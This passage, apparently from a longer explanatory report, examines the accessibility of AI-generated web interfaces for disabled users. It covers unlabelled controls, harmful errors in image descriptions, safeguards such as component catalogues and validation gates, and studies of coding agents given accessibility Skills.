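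Most of the generated meal planners had fields like this, and some had buttons with no name. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a literature review, describes a comparison of three commercial products that build sites from a prompt (Dorik, Relume and Wix). All three also left many buttons unlabelled, and only Relume did well enough in a screen reader test to count as partially accessible.

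An accessible name can also work for a blind user and fail for someone else. One of the course catalogues that Huq and colleagues generated had a button with the visible text "EpochHistory, in context" and the accessible name "Go to course catalog". A screen reader user hears a sensible description. But someone who cannot use their hands and controls the computer by voice would say "click EpochHistory", and the software may find no button with that name. Deleting the hidden label fixes this, because the browser then uses the visible text as the name.

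Such hidden labels are part of ARIA, a set of code attributes that describe a page's parts to assistive technology. Adding more of them does not necessarily help. According to News Wire, home pages with ARIA averaged 59 detected errors in 2026, compared with 42 for pages without it. WebAIM cautions that pages with ARIA are also more complex, so the attributes may not be causing the errors. Still, a wrong label can be worse than a missing one because the user has no reason to doubt it.

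Some controls have good names but don't work from a keyboard. Many of the generated course catalogues had scrolling panels that keyboard users could not scroll. On such a page, Ana could read only the top of a list.

### Charts that exist only as pictures

Huq and colleagues also asked for a travel journal with an interactive pie chart of the trip's costs and bar charts for each category. Many of the charts had no accessible name. Others had the wrong role, or clickable parts nested inside an element marked as a graphic. A sighted user can click the "hotels" slice to see what each night cost, but a blind user may hear only "graphic", or a string of numbers from the axis, and never learn that the slices can be clicked.

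The usual way to make a chart accessible to blind users is to state its main point in a sentence, such as "Hotels took half of the budget", and follow it with a table of the same figures. This should be easier for a generated chart than for an old scanned one, because the system already has the numbers. Copying them into the table with ordinary code is safer than having the model retype them, because a blind user couldn't catch the model's mistakes by comparing the table with the chart.

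### Screens that change under the user

Screen readers present a page one item at a time, so a blind user has to build a picture of it gradually. For *CORAL*, Kanchi, So and Gajos (2026) interviewed 11 blind and low-vision screen reader users about how they do this. Participants relied on memory when using familiar sites and looked for patterns common to many sites when using new ones. After pressing a button, they often checked manually whether the expected change had happened. Until they explored the page again, they could miss changes they hadn't triggered.

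A generated interface can cause both kinds of change much more often. Suppose Ana asks for a later dinner and the system rebuilds her whole page. If the new code replaces the button she was on, the browser loses her place, and she may have to press Tab dozens of times to get back, which hurts her hands. Someone who operates a computer with a single switch could need several minutes. A person using a magnifier sees only a small part of the screen and may not notice that the rest has changed.

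The system could instead replace only the dinner entry and leave the keyboard focus where it was. It could also put "Dinner moved to 9 pm" in an element with the role `status`, so that screen readers announce the new text without moving the keyboard focus. A screen reader typically won't announce the same words if they appear in an ordinary paragraph. A page that ChatGPT wrote for *From Code to Compliance* (2025) had a carousel whose contents changed without any notice to screen reader users.

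Kanchi and colleagues tried to solve the problem from the user's side, with a browser extension that uses AI to describe what has just changed on the page. The eight people who tested it reported spending less time and effort on checking. However, some descriptions were incomplete, and listening to them while using the page took extra attention.

Learned routines are harder to protect than the user's place on a page. Someone with a memory impairment may pay a bill by following the same steps every month. If the system generates a new payment page each time, those steps stop working, even when every button has a correct name. Generated designs can vary a great deal even when the prompt is the same. In *Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI*, Sawicki, Leś and colleagues (2026) gave three models from early 2025 the same prompts three times each. DeepSeek R1 followed different conventions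 each time, and experts scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three versions of one chat screen at 39%, 62% and 74%.

Newer models vary too. When Huq and colleagues repeated identical set-ups three times, the best and worst versions differed by an average of 6.6 points on a 100-point accessibility score. A person could therefore learn to use a screen that works for them and get a less accessible one the next day. Saving and reusing the layout would prevent this, but it would also remove some of the flexibility that makes generated interfaces attractive.

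### Chat as a barrier

Even a chat window, which has few parts, can be hard to use with a screen reader. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people in the United States who use generative AI with a screen reader for *More Than Just Access*. Participants described prompt fields without labels, buttons whose purpose was unclear, and copying that didn't work. One participant heard the screen reader read the answer aloud but could not find it on the page to copy it.

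Participants also said that access had improved significantly over time, which made them more willing to treat the remaining barriers as temporary. But Dey and colleagues recruited only people who already used these tools, and selected them partly for how often they did so, so the study would have missed anyone who had given up because a prompt field was unlabelled.

*Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots* (2025), an audit of 106 website chatbots, attributes many of their accessibility failures to inconsistent code, poor structure and developers who know little about accessibility. None of these problems is technically difficult to fix. *Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes an accessible chat that was refined with a blind co-author. It announces when the AI is "thinking" and reads out each answer as it arrives. Every message has a heading,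 so that users can jump between messages, and a hidden label that identifies the speaker. The chat also keeps the user's place when new text appears.

Blind people who want to build interfaces themselves with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have to find out that it has a screen reader mode and turn it on. The mode turns menus into numbered lists and rings a bell when the agent needs the user's attention. But according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it does not start automatically when a screen reader is running.

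Many people with intellectual disabilities cannot use a chat interface even when its controls are labelled. They have to know what the system can do, put a request into words and notice when the answer doesn't address it. With a menu, they only have to recognise the option they want. Long answers make chat harder to use, because the one thing the person needs to do may be in the fourth paragraph.

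The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for this. It reports a 2025 survey of 1,735 adults in the United States, 1,070 of them disabled, and 19 disability organisations helped shape the questions. Its chapter *Harms of AI in Various Contexts* reports that 10% of disabled participants had met an accessibility barrier while learning to use AI, compared with 4% of the others. Training that was too hard to understand was one of the most common barriers, and one autistic participant with ADHD complained of technical documentation that was "a wall of text". A chatbot that answers a simple question in six paragraphs creates much the same obstacle, although these results concern learning materials and do not single out people with intellectual disabilities.

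Voice input helps some people but excludes others. In the same survey, people with speech disabilities and deaf and hard-of-hearing people had particular trouble getting voice systems to understand them. Participants described constantly repeating themselves or changing how they spoke. The American Foundation for the Blind counted older assistants such as Siri as AI, so newer systems may do better.

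### Answers that the user cannot check

Suppose Tom, who has an intellectual disability, asks an assistant to simplify the refund rules for a train ticket. The original rules allow a refund if he cancels at least 48 hours before departure. The simplified version reads, "You can cancel and get your money back." This sentence would do well on any test of reading level, but it leaves out the deadline, so Tom cancels the night before and loses his money. He asked for a simpler version because he couldn't follow the original, so he would have trouble noticing that the deadline is missing.

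Image descriptions put blind people in the same position. The Pulitzer Center's *Blind Internet Users Struggle With Error-Prone AI Aids* reports that Jakob Rosin, a prominent member of Estonia's blind community, was going through a sports club's list of events when the audio described a toilet. A user can at least notice an error that absurd. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) points out that when a screen reader mispronounces a word, the user can still go through it letter by letter. But if a model invents something in a picture, the user has only the model's description to go on.

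Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, used the American Foundation for the Blind's survey to examine how often such errors hurt people. They analysed answers from 622 people who had used AI to describe images or read text aloud, 290 of them blind or with low vision. Of these 290, 21% said a mistake had harmed them, compared with 9% of sighted users. One respondent asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medication and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Another would have made serious mistakes on their tax return if they had not checked the AI's information with a human.

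Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users suffer more harm because they cannot check the picture and because they use the tools for riskier tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but frequency of use must also matter. About half of the blind and low-vision users relied on these descriptions daily, compared with 9% of sighted users, so they had many more chances to encounter an error. The figures also include only the mistakes that people noticed. An instruction to chew a cream is obviously wrong, but if the tool had said to apply it twice a day instead of once, the user might never have known.

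Disabled users were also somewhat more likely than non-disabled users to rate the descriptions as mostly accurate (59% against 52%), but less likely to rate AI captions that way (50% against 59%). The foundation concludes that disabled people are better able to detect errors in captions than in descriptions. That fits the results for descriptions but doesn't explain why disabled people rated captions lower than non-disabled people did. Of the 527 disabled caption users, 473 had full hearing, so most could check the captions just as well as the non-disabled users could.

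The participants in Dey and colleagues' interviews dealt with the risk by using AI for minor tasks and asking a person about money or medicine. This only works if they can tell in advance which answers will matter. Several relied on what they already knew, and one caught a wrong measurement only because they were familiar with the subject. Relying on prior knowledge works less well the more a person needs the description. Dey and colleagues recommend that tools indicate when confidence in an answer is low, which would help as long as wrong answers aren't rated as high-confidence.

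Some people would not need these descriptions if the original were accessible. The participant with the tax return used AI because the forms did not work with a screen reader. Pope Tech's *The Human Side of the Web with Jared Smith* (2026) cites a WebAIM survey of screen reader users in which 92% used AI in some way to improve their experience online, but 84% thought more accessible websites would make a bigger difference than better assistive technology.

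## How do output constraints and prompt templates work?

To keep faults and stereotypes out of a generated interface, developers have to control the model's output before anyone uses it. Their methods differ mainly in how much they can enforce. An instruction such as "label every button" only makes labels more likely. A system that builds every button from tested code can guarantee a real button, but not a correct label.

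| Safeguard | What it can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a prompt | Nothing, though it makes some outputs more likely | The model ignores it or follows part of it |
| Prompt template | Every request carries the same instructions | The same as for any other instruction |
| Catalogue of components | The interface contains only parts that the developer has approved | Wrong labels, a confusing order, false or demeaning text |
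| List of forbidden words | Those exact words never reach the user, if a program checks the output | The same idea in other words |
| Validation gate | Output that fails the check never reaches the user | Any fault that the check misses |

### Instructions and templates

An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of one, from a probability distribution $P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ that depends on all the text so far. An instruction such as "label every button" is part of that text, and it raises the probability that the model labels each button, but seldom to 1. If the model labels each button correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 buttons on a page have correct labels is $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%.

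Some instructions have much weaker effects. For example, when Dash and colleagues instructed models to cover all nine disability groups, the number of groups that smaller models covered barely changed.

A prompt template keeps instructions consistent by reusing accessibility rules that are written once. Disabled people can review those rules, and the hairdresser who wants a booking page doesn't have to know they exist. The template also controls what information about the user goes into the prompt. For example, a slot for "needs every action to work from the keyboard" can keep Ana's diagnosis out of it. But the filled-in template is still an ordinary prompt, and the model may ignore part of it.

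Developers can go further by interfering with the choice of tokens. With a feature usually called structured output, software removes every token that would break a required format and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

$$P'(x) = \frac{P(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \in A]}{\sum_{y \in A} P(y)}$$

Here $A$ is the set of tokens that the format allows at that point. If the format requires a field called `label`, the model cannot leave it out. It can still fill the field with "button" or "Delete", because the format only requires some text there.

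### Catalogues of approved components

Designers have asked for constraints on what generative tools produce. In *The GenUI Study* (Chen, Knearem and Li, 2025), 37 designers, researchers, product managers and engineers at one large technology company each spent a week on a small project with a generative design tool. When they discussed limits on the tool's output, they worried most about whether the output followed their company's design system, its library of approved components and styles. One designer said the tool should not invent components outside that library. Others suggested warning people whose edits broke the rules, or adding a step to correct the generated parts.

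They also often mentioned accessibility as a constraint. Two designers had noticed accessibility problems that they thought the tool should have corrected automatically. One engineer's example of good practice was a tooltip that appears when the mouse hovers over a button, which is of little use to someone who cannot use a mouse. People can evidently want accessible output without knowing which rules would produce it.

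A2UI, an open protocol from Google, restricts how an AI agent can build an app's interface. The agent sends a structured description of the interface instead of page code, and a program in the app, called the renderer, draws it from the app's own components. The agent may use only the components listed in a catalogue. According to A2UI's *Catalogs*, the basic catalogue has 18 components, including buttons, text fields and tabs, and companies can write their own. The agent's software also adds the catalogue's descriptions and design guidance to the model's prompt. In *A2UI 1.0*, Motwani (2026) announced the protocol's first stable version on 11 November and named Atlassian and Bloomberg among the companies building with it.

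In version 1.0, the plus button of the bill splitter might look like this:

```json
{"id": "add", "component": "Button", "child": "plus_icon",
 "@accessibility": {"label": "Add a person"},
 "action": {"event": {"name": "add_person"}}}
```

If the developer has built the button component properly, the fake button made from a `div` cannot occur. As with Jelly's fixed rules, one correction to the component would also fix every screen that uses it. Google's *Introducing A2UI* lists security first among the protocol's principles, because running code that a model has just written can be dangerous. Restricting the model to the developer's components also helps accessibility.

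The label is still up to the model, and the `@accessibility` line is optional. A2UI's version 0.9 schema, which defines what a valid message contains, requires an agent to supply only one of the properties common to all components, an identifier. The 1.0 specification, A2UI (2025), explains that a general schema cannot determine which properties hold visible text or which components respond to the user, so it places requirements on developers. Renderers must pass any labels on to assistive technology and, when a label is missing, derive a default from the visible text. Tools that check catalogues must verify that interactive components require a label or have a fallback. These requirements protect a button that shows "Send" better than one that shows only a plus sign, which has no words for the renderer to use.

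One of the specification's examples would exclude some users by causing the same trouble for voice control as the "EpochHistory" button. In the example, a button shows "Submit" but has the explicit label "Send Form", which screen readers must announce. WCAG success criterion 2.5.3 (level A) requires the accessible name to contain the visible text, so a renderer that followed the example would produce a page that fails WCAG.

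A2UI also added live regions in version 1.0, so an agent can now request screen reader announcements such as "Dinner moved to 9 pm". Google's Android renderer still uses version 0.9.1, so agents cannot request these announcements there, although an app's developers could program them.

A company that writes its own catalogue can make more things mandatory. It could define a chart component that requires a one-sentence summary and the underlying figures, and have the component draw the data table itself. Every chart from that catalogue would then have a table, whatever the model had learned from other websites. Placement rules can also prevent structural faults, for instance by allowing only menu items inside a menu. When a message breaks a rule, the validating software can return an error that locates and briefly explains the fault, and the model can try again.

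How strictly these constraints apply depends on the software around the model. Version 0.8 of A2UI was designed for structured output, but since version 0.9 the schema has gone into the prompt instead. That allows richer components, but the model can break the format, so a program has to check the result. Not every program acts on the problems it finds. A2UI's documentation tells agents to send no interface if the app supports none of their catalogues. AG2, a framework for building agents, adds a note about such a mismatch to the prompt and logs a warning, but never blocks the output.

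### Forbidden words and validation gates

Catalogues do not control what the text says. The simplest way to restrict its wording is a list of forbidden phrases, such as "wheelchair-bound" or "confined to a wheelchair". If the list is only in the prompt, it is one more instruction that the model may not follow, but a program that searches the finished text will find every exact match. Anyone can also read the list to see what it bans.

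But a list of banned phrases would let Ana's weekend plan through. "Quiet hotel", "short drive" and "bring a carer" are too harmless to ban, and the list can't detect that concerts are missing. Longer lists also cause more false alarms. A ban on "suffers from" would reject a warning that the old town suffers from steep kerbs, and some bans would censor words that disabled people use about themselves.

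A word search is a simple validation gate, a check that can reject generated output, have the model regenerate it, or send it to a person. Some gates compute an exact answer, such as whether the contrast ratio between two colours reaches 4.5:1. Others make an estimate, such as whether a simplified text means the same as the original.

A system can score its own output without blocking output that scores too low. The page generator that Chen and colleagues built, for example, stops after its last round even if no page has reached the target score. The people who later compared its pages with chat answers rated seven qualities, including clarity and visual appeal, but not accessibility.

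### A system for medication instructions

Jerry, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Accessible Interface*, combine prompt templates, tested layouts and validation gates in one prototype. The researchers work at two universities in Madrid, and their example extends Access2meet, a platform for video consultations that offers subtitles and plain-language versions of what people say. After an appointment, the system rewrites the doctor's medication instructions for a patient who has a mild cognitive disability and a hearing impairment. It works in seven steps:

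1. The system reads the patient's profile, which holds only the information it needs for adapting the page.
2. It activates the rules that match the profile. Each rule links a condition, such as "requires cognitive support", to a change, such as simplifying the text.
3. It fills a prompt template with the doctor's note, the active rules and details from the profile.
4. An LLM with extra training on plain-language and easy-to-read texts writes the simplified instructions and the descriptions that go with the pictograms.
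5. Gates check whether the text is readable, keeps the original meaning and makes only claims that the note supports. If it fails, the model tries again or a person reviews it.
6. The system chooses a layout and puts the text into page templates that, according to Jerry and colleagues, already conform to WCAG 2.2 and to EN 301 549, the European accessibility standard.
7. The page asks the patient how well they understood it, and the system records the answer and how they used the page. Designers can use these records to improve the rules and templates.

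The system also logs which user need, rule and part of a standard led to each change. If a patient misunderstands an instruction, an auditor can see which rules were active when the model wrote it. The log helps people find the cause of an error, but it does not show whether the text was correct.

The rules come from seven "derived accessibility requirements". The table lists them in shortened form, and its last column adds what a program could and could not check.

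| Requirement | Reason given | What a program could check |
|---|---|---|
| DAR-01: Rewrite the content in plain language | Cognitive disability | Word and sentence length, but not whether this patient understands |
| DAR-02: Divide instructions into steps | Cognitive disability | That the page has numbered steps, but not easily that each step makes sense |
| DAR-03: Add pictograms to key medical actions | Cognitive disability | That there is a pictogram, but less reliably that it shows the right action |
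| DAR-04: Replace sound with visual alternatives | Hearing impairment | That the page has no audio, but less easily that the visual version is complete |
| DAR-05: Show critical information in high contrast | Hearing impairment | The contrast, but not which information is critical |
| DAR-06: Use large touch targets | Motor or cognitive load | The size of each target |
| DAR-07: Use short phrases and bullet points | General clarity | The length and layout, but not whether the model cut something important |

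Jerry and colleagues label the column of reasons "User Need", but several entries are disabilities. A cognitive disability may make it hard to read long words, remember when to take a tablet or keep track of several steps, and these problems call for different help. The profile entry in the example, `cognitiveSupport: true`, avoids naming a diagnosis, but an on/off setting gives the model no information about which kind of support the patient needs.

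DAR-05 is also odd, because people with hearing loss may depend more on what they see but don't necessarily need stronger contrast than other people. The requirement cites WCAG criterion 1.4.3, which already applies to every page the system makes, so DAR-05 either repeats the basic standard or adds something Jerry and colleagues don't specify.

The seven requirements don't include keeping every condition in the doctor's note. Dropping some conditions can even help the model meet DAR-07, because a phrase is usually shorter without its "if" or "unless".

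### The ibuprofen instruction

In Jerry and colleagues' example, the doctor's note reads: "You should take Ibuprofen 400mg every 8 hours unless you experience gastric discomfort." The template has an instruction to simplify the note in plain language and add pictograms, and the profile slots contain `cognitiveSupport: true` and `auditoryExclusion: true`. The model has to produce a plain-language version, a version with pictograms and a sequence of steps.

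A good set of steps might be:

1. Take 400 mg of ibuprofen.
2. Wait 8 hours before you take it again.
3. If your stomach hurts, do not take any more.

The page would show these steps in large, high-contrast text with a pictogram beside each one. It would need a visual reminder instead of an alarm sound, because the patient might not hear it.

Now suppose the model leaves out step 3. The page is tidier and easier to read. The patient gets stomach pain, checks the page and, following the steps, takes another dose eight hours later, even though the doctor had warned against taking the drug with stomach pain. This is the same kind of error as the missing refund deadline in Tom's train ticket rules, but here it could injure someone.

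The readability gate would not stop this version, because two short steps are easier to read than three. A factual gate that checks only for unsupported claims would not stop it either, because the doctor did say to take 400 mg every 8 hours. That gate would be more useful if the model wrote "take one tablet", which could be the wrong dose because the note does not give the tablets' strength.

The gate that checks meaning, which Jerry and colleagues call semantic fidelity, should catch the missing step. It has to look for each statement in the note on the page, as well as check the page against the note. Jerry and colleagues don't say how their gate does this, and they give no pass mark for any gate.

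Selecting by a crude similarity score, such as $2m/(a+b)$, would give the wrong version. Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of words in the two texts, and $m$ is the number they share. The doctor's sentence has 13 words, counting "400mg" as one.

| Simplified version | Words | Shared with the note | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take ibuprofen 400mg every 8 hours unless your stomach hurts. | 10 | 7 | 14/23 = 0.61 |
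| Take ibuprofen 400mg every 8 hours. | 6 | 6 | 12/19 = 0.63 |

The dangerous version scores higher because it copies the doctor's words, while the safe version replaces "gastric discomfort" with something the patient can understand. Measures that compare meanings instead of words should treat the two phrases as equivalent. But if the gate gives a whole page one score, one missing condition among ten correct instructions may hardly lower that score.

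Jerry and colleagues also list the prototype's lack of automated verification beyond rule-based checks as a limitation. That is hard to reconcile with a gate that can detect changes in a text's meaning. A rule could still catch this error, for example by requiring an "if" or "unless" on the page whenever the note contains one.

A safer design would put the condition in a required field instead of leaving it to the model's prose. A catalogue could contain a medication card with required fields for the drug, dose, interval and reasons to stop, and the card could always show the reasons in the same place. If the model left the reasons field empty, the schema would reject the card. A pharmacist or doctor would still have to confirm the entries, because the model could wrongly write "none", but four short fields are much quicker to check than a page of rewritten text.

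Patient feedback would probably not expose the error, because someone who has read two simple steps may well report, correctly, that they understood everything on the page.

### How much a gate can achieve

Suppose a model writes 1,000 sets of instructions, of which 200 are faulty, and the gate catches half of the faulty ones. The system rejects those 100 and shows the other 900, so the faulty share falls from 20% to 11%. If the model rewrites the rejected sets with the same chance of error, the share stays at 11% however many times it tries.

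In general, let $p$ be the share of outputs that are faulty and $s$ the share of faults that the gate catches. Each attempt produces a faulty text that passes with probability $p(1-s)$ and a rejected text with probability $ps$. If the attempts are independent and the gate never rejects a good text, the faulty share of accepted output is

$$p(1-s)\left[1 + ps + (ps)^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

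| Faults the gate catches | Faulty share shown if the model gets 20% wrong | Faulty share shown if the model gets 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 0.5% |

If a model gets 5% of pages wrong, a gate that catches half the faults leaves about the same share of pages faulty as a gate that catches 90% when the model gets 20% wrong. With the weaker model, the gate would have to catch 96% of faults to bring that share down to 1%, which would still leave one in a hundred medication pages wrong.

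Real gates also reject good texts. If a gate rejects a share $f$ of them, the faulty share becomes

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

With $p = 0.2$, $s = 0.5$ and $f = 0.3$, that is 15% instead of 11%. If the gate rejects good and faulty texts equally often, it has no effect on quality and only makes the patient wait. The word-overlap score could even reduce quality, since it rates the version without the warning higher.

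The average also doesn't show which faults get through. Suppose 10% of the texts are hard to read and another 10% leave out a warning. A gate that catches every unreadable text but no missing warnings catches half of all faults, so the formula again gives 11%. The remaining faulty texts all have the dangerous fault, a missing warning. Their share has risen from 10% to 11% because some of the rewritten texts also lack the warning. A test of such a gate should therefore report how many faults of each kind the gate catches.

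Retries are seldom independent. If DAR-07 causes the model to drop the "unless" from a particular note, the model may drop it on every attempt. Then $p = 1$ for that note, and the formula gives a faulty share of 1 for any gate that misses some faults. The system retries until the gate misses the fault, then shows the patient the faulty text. Error messages can improve later attempts, which is their purpose in A2UI, but only for faults the gate has detected. A limit on retries, after which a person takes over, would keep the system from retrying indefinitely until a faulty text passes. Jerry and colleagues provide for human review but don't say how many failures should trigger it.

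The reviewer also has to be available before the patient reads the page. Jerry and colleagues describe a system that runs automatically, with experts who review flagged cases and inspect the logs afterwards. If the gate misses an error and an expert finds it in the log a week later, the correction helps only later patients.

### Can these safeguards prevent bias?

Jerry and colleagues write that their co-designed templates reduce bias, and they count "explicit constraints preventing biased or exclusionary outputs" among their safeguards. But they don't list any constraint against bias. Their seven requirements concern language, layout, pictograms, sound, contrast and target size, and the example template contains nothing about stereotypes or tone. They also don't test the claim, so for now it describes what they hope the system will do. They leave evaluation with users to a later study, which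 is meant to measure trust, comprehension and preference, among other things.

The gates they describe are poor substitutes for a bias check. Readability formulas, for example, mostly measure the length of words and sentences. A common one for English, Flesch reading ease, is

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text, and anything above 90 counts as very easy. If the chatbot told Ana, "You should rest. A carer can go out for you," that reply would score 109. The formula doesn't measure what the sentences mean. Patronising text may score high, because people who talk down to adults often use short words and short sentences.

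Similarity scores compare the output with a source, so they cannot detect bias that is already in the source. If a doctor's note calls a patient "difficult", a faithful simplification keeps the insult. When the chatbot plans Ana's weekend, there is no source text to compare with. If the model adds one demeaning sentence to a long, otherwise accurate page, the page's score barely falls.

A factual gate could catch some bias, because stereotypes sometimes appear as invented facts. If the ibuprofen page included "Ask your carer to give you the tablet", the gate should flag it because the doctor never mentioned a carer. It would not flag "Well done for taking your medicine!", which makes no claim to check against the doctor's note.

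Designers could write constraints against bias that a program can at least partly test. For example, a constraint could let a change in the profile alter a page's wording and layout, but not its facts or options unless a stated need explains the difference. As in the comparison for Ana's weekend, the system could generate the page with and without `cognitiveSupport: true` and compare the doses, intervals and warnings. A person would review any unexplained difference. This test would have a good chance of finding the missing "unless", provided the model kept it in the ordinary version. It would not find wording that treats an adult patient like a child, because both versions could contain the same dose and warning.

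## Do accessibility rules make generated interfaces more usable?

Accessibility rules make generated websites pass more automated checks. It is less certain that they make the sites easier to use, because few researchers have asked disabled people to try them. In the most thorough test so far, Huq and colleagues had coding agents build 90 websites and then rebuilt some with accessibility instructions. The instructions reduced detectable faults, and three blind testers reported slightly fewer problems, but more of the sites' functions stopped working.

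### Ninety websites without safeguards

Huq and colleagues first measured what agents do when prompts don't mention accessibility. They wrote one prompt for each of their three projects, the course catalogue, the meal planner and the travel journal. The prompts described features, such as an area for viewing course materials, but not how to code them. Three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode) then built 30 versions of each site using four models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max.

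Accessibility scans often cover only the first page of a site, so they miss faults in a form that opens later. For each of these sites, an AI agent therefore wrote a script that carried out a visitor's tasks, such as creating a recipe and adding it to the weekly plan, and saved copies of the page along the way. Three checkers (axe-core, IBM's Equal Access Accessibility Checker and QualWeb) scanned the copies, and the researchers merged the reports.

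Every site had at least two faulty elements. The average was 80.43, and the worst site had 425, mostly because of pale text. Fifty-eight sites broke criterion 4.1.2, which covers names, roles and states. The choice of model made a difference. Sonnet 5 averaged 92.85 on the study's 100-point scale, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 84.77. Telling a model to reason for longer made no significant difference.

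Yet 80 of the 90 sites passed every functional test. A script can press a button that has no name because it can find the button by its position in the code, so a site can pass these tests even if it has working functions that a blind person might not be able to find.

### How a high score can hide a blocked task

The study's accessibility score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{VP + CB}{2}\right)$$

where $VP$ (violation prevalence) is the share of a site's elements that have a detected fault, and $CB$ (criterion breadth) is the share of the success criteria covered by the checkers that the site breaks at least once. The researchers included $CB$ so that one very common fault, such as pale text, would not dominate the score.

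Suppose the hairdresser's booking site has 200 elements, and the checkers cover 40 criteria. The site has a single fault, which is that the button for confirming an appointment is an icon with no accessible name. Then $VP = 1/200 = 0.005$ and $CB = 1/40 = 0.025$, so the site scores

$$100\left(1 - \frac{0.005 + 0.025}{2}\right) = 98.5$$

The best of the 90 real sites scored 97.24. But a blind customer who has chosen a haircut and a time hears only "button" at the last step, and can't tell whether it books or cancels the appointment.

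Suppose a second booking site has a proper label on that button, but 30 of its 200 elements are in pale grey text. Its $VP$ is 0.15, its $CB$ is again 0.025, and it scores 91.25. The blind customer can book there without trouble, but someone with low vision may not be able to read the prices. The score therefore ranks the two sites in the wrong order for the blind customer, though possibly in the right order for the customer with low vision.

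The difficulty is that the score is an average, and a task is a chain. If booking takes $k$ steps, and $a_i$ is 1 when a given customer can do step $i$ and 0 when they can't, then the customer can finish only if

$$a_1 \times a_2 \times \dots \times a_k = 1$$

If one of eight steps is blocked, the customer can complete 88% of the steps and still be unable to book an appointment. A higher average score therefore indicates fewer faults, but it doesn't show that more people can finish their task.

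### Adding a Skill

A Skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a coding agent can use for a particular kind of task. Huq and colleagues found 3,658 different Skills for web accessibility on the code-sharing site GitHub and picked two of the 50 most widely copied. One covers many WCAG criteria and includes code examples and links to testing tools. The other covers only contrast and includes three scripts that calculate it.

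Nearly all of the 50 Skills run only when a person asks for them, which the hairdresser would not know to do. The researchers therefore reworded the two Skills so that the agent would use them without being asked after building a site. They then reran 24 of the original set-ups with each Skill. These included eight from each project, with both high and low scorers among the 24.

| Average of 24 matched websites | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
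|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with a contrast fault | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional tests passed | 97.44% | 78.43% | 94.27% |
| Runs in which the agent ran an accessibility check | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Tokens used | 2.84 million | 4.36 million | 4.01 million |

The fall in contrast faults is large. The gain in the overall score is harder to judge, because the same set-up gives different results each time. The general Skill added 4.07 points on average, which is less than the typical gap of 6.6 points between the best and worst of three identical runs. The score rose in 19 of 24 pairs and fell in the other 5. Chance is unlikely to explain the gain (p = 0.004), but someone who builds a single site with the Skill can't count on a higher score.

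The benefit also depended on the project. All eight travel journals improved, and the meal planners' average score rose from 84.22 to 91.40. Four of the course catalogues improved and four got worse, because the new versions had much the same pale text and mismatched labels as the old ones.

With the general Skill, the agent mentioned accessibility in every run whose reasoning the researchers could read, but it ran no accessibility checks in more than half of the 24 runs. The contrast Skill included ready-to-run scripts, and agents used them far more often. The two Skills did not differ significantly in their effect on contrast, however, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from running checks and how much from reading the advice.

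### Sites that stopped working

The drop in functional test pass rates is the most worrying result. With the general Skill, the meal planners' pass rate fell from 93.06% to 62.50%, and the rates for the catalogues and journals each fell by more than 12 percentage points. Huq and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that models write less correct code when they also have to follow rules on style or security, but they don't say which functions broke.

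The averages also don't show how the failures were spread. A score of 62.50% could come from three completely broken planners and five perfect ones, or from a few broken features on every planner. The difference matters to users because a developer would notice a completely broken site before putting it online, but might easily miss one button that no longer saves a recipe.

The failures may also have inflated the accessibility scores. The meal planners had both the largest gain in score and the largest loss of function. If a broken planner never opens its recipe form, the checkers can't find unlabelled fields in that form. Such failures can't explain the whole improvement, since the contrast Skill raised the score by 4.50 points while reducing function by only about 3 points. But a test of an accessibility safeguard should at least compare the same screens before and after. The researchers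 recommend testing a site's functions again after every accessibility fix, which a coding agent could do automatically.

### What blind testers found

Three blind people tried six of the sites, one pair from each project. In each pair, one site came from a run without a Skill and the other from the same set-up with the general Skill. Everyone did the same tasks, and the researchers counted the problems each person confirmed. Each cell in the table gives one number per tester, always in the same order.

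| Website | Faulty elements found by checkers, no Skill | Problems reported, no Skill | Problems reported, general Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 10, 7, 5 | 9, 5, 6 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |

In the nine comparisons, testers reported fewer problems with the Skill in five, the same number in three and more in one. The total fell by about a sixth, from 38 to 32. This points in the same direction as the automated scores, but three people testing three pairs of sites provide only weak evidence. The counts also leave out severity. A drop from ten problems to nine could mean the removal of a minor annoyance or of the one fault that had prevented a tester from saving a recipe.

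The checkers found the most faulty elements in the travel journal, but the testers reported the fewest problems there (7 in total). The meal planner had 15 faulty elements and 22 reported problems. Some difference is inevitable because the two counts use different units. A person may describe a chart with 20 unlabelled parts as one problem, whereas a checker may count 20 elements. Filling in a long recipe form also gives a person more chances to get stuck than reading about a trip.

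A more basic reason is that the testers were blind, so they could not notice whether text contrast had improved. Low contrast was the most common fault on the 90 sites and the one that the Skills reduced most clearly. People with low vision could have noticed a difference, but none took part. The user tests therefore neither support nor contradict the study's strongest result.

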